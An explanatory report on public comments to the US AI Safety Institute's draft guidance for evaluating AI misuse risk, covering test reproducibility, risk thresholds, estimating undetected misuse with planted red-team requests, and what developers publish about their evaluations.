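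Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document* (2024) was the clearest success. In the first draft, the institute asked developers to describe each test in enough detail for others to reproduce it. The Stanford researchers thought developers would interpret this in different ways, and proposed naming the necessary details: data collection, preprocessing, prompts, inference parameters (settings such as how much randomness the model uses) and any models used for grading. The second draft contains the same list. Such details can decide a test's result, and the researchers cited a study in which changing only a prompt's format shifted a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

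They had less success with contamination, the overlap between training data and test questions. They wanted developers to publish how much there was. The institute recommends measuring it but does not list the result among the things to document for Practice 4.1.

Titus and Langevin found little direction in the first draft on how to compare models. They suggested considering a model's "available affordances", the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. Two models with equal scores can have very different affordances if one can only answer questions and the other can browse the web, run programs and order supplies. The second draft includes more on tools and a worked example of a proxy comparison, but developers still have to judge how much such differences matter.

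#### When to set a limit

Commenters disagreed about when a developer should decide how much risk is too much. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) asked the institute to recommend that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it. CDT and Data & Society had criticised the first draft for placing this decision too early. They argued that a sensible limit depends on things a developer learns later, such as what safeguards cost, how well they work and what benefits the model brings.

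A developer can satisfy both by setting a limit before testing, recording its reasons, and publicly explaining what it has learned if it later changes the limit. This would also meet CDT and Data & Society's request for more openness about how companies weigh risks and benefits. The institute removed its advice on setting a threshold for each threat profile, although neither group had asked it to.

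#### Measuring the misuse that developers miss

The Institute for Security and Technology proposed adding a Practice 6.6 to the guidance, under which developers would track which misuse they detect, which misuse they miss at first, and why safeguards fail. Practice 6.1 already recommends checking detection systems from time to time, including by red-teaming, but the proposal would make this a continuing measurement. The institute did not criticise the advice on capability tests or red-teaming.

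The difficulty is that a developer doesn't know about the misuse it missed. One solution is to plant examples. Suppose a red team secretly sends Heron 200 forbidden requests among its ordinary traffic, and the detection system catches 170, or 85%. If the system also catches 340 real cases in the same month, the developer can estimate the true number as

340 / 0.85 = 400

so it probably missed about 60. The estimate will be too low if real criminals disguise their requests better than the red team did. Still, this is a measurement that a small company with a hosted model could afford to repeat every month.

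This kind of monitoring involves looking at customers' conversations, which may contain private information. In its comments on the second draft, CDT pointed to methods that show the developer only anonymised, aggregated information, and said that at least one major company had begun to develop them. Aggregated data can reveal a new pattern of misuse, but the developer needs another system to identify the account behind it.

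### What developers report

Readers can check all these objections against companies' own publications, since a measurement that has already been published is clearly possible. The examples below come from 2025 and 2026.

| Measurement in the guidance | Example | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests and comparison with other models | Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 open models on four biology tests | The tests do not measure help in a laboratory |
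| Uplift study on a computer | Anthropic tested 33 biologists for Claude Mythos Preview | Nobody carried out the plans |
| Uplift study in a laboratory | Active Site, a non-profit, tested 153 novices | The models are now out of date |
| Red-teaming of safeguards | Anthropic had 183 outsiders attack its filters | Each spent only about 16 hours on average |
| Marginal and overall risk | Anthropic assesses both in regular risk reports | Developers do not use consistent baselines |
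| Likelihood and impact in numbers | SaferAI, a non-profit, modelled nine types of cyberattack | The ranges are too wide to decide a release |

A large developer can evidently do much of what the institute recommends. Many companies can run tests that need only a model and a computer. Trials with human participants take more money and time, and laboratory trials remain rare. A government laboratory and a non-profit ran the two described earlier. The estimates in the last row depend mostly on facts about attackers and victims, so a bigger testing budget would not narrow them much.

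Practice 1.3 suggests checking past risk assessments against what proxy models later did, but this is hard to carry out. A developer needs an old forecast specific enough to test, a record of the harm that followed, and a way to tell which model contributed to it.

Independent reviews show that reporting lags behind testing. Stanford HAI cited a May 2024 index of 14 major developers, which found that only three had tests for intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce. The later STREAM review of reports on chemical and biological tests found that none met all the criteria, which suggests that the problem persists.

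SIIA said companies might withhold details because disclosing them could expose the companies to lawsuits and give attackers a "roadmap". The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding a dangerous protocol or the exact rules of a filter. The Stanford researchers suggested partial disclosure in such cases. For instance, a developer could publish the code that turns test questions into prompts and keep the rest of its software private.

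Reports often omit basic facts about the experts and tools involved in a test, and neither reason explains why. A developer that has run a test already knows these facts and could publish them at almost no cost, without new science or secret intelligence.
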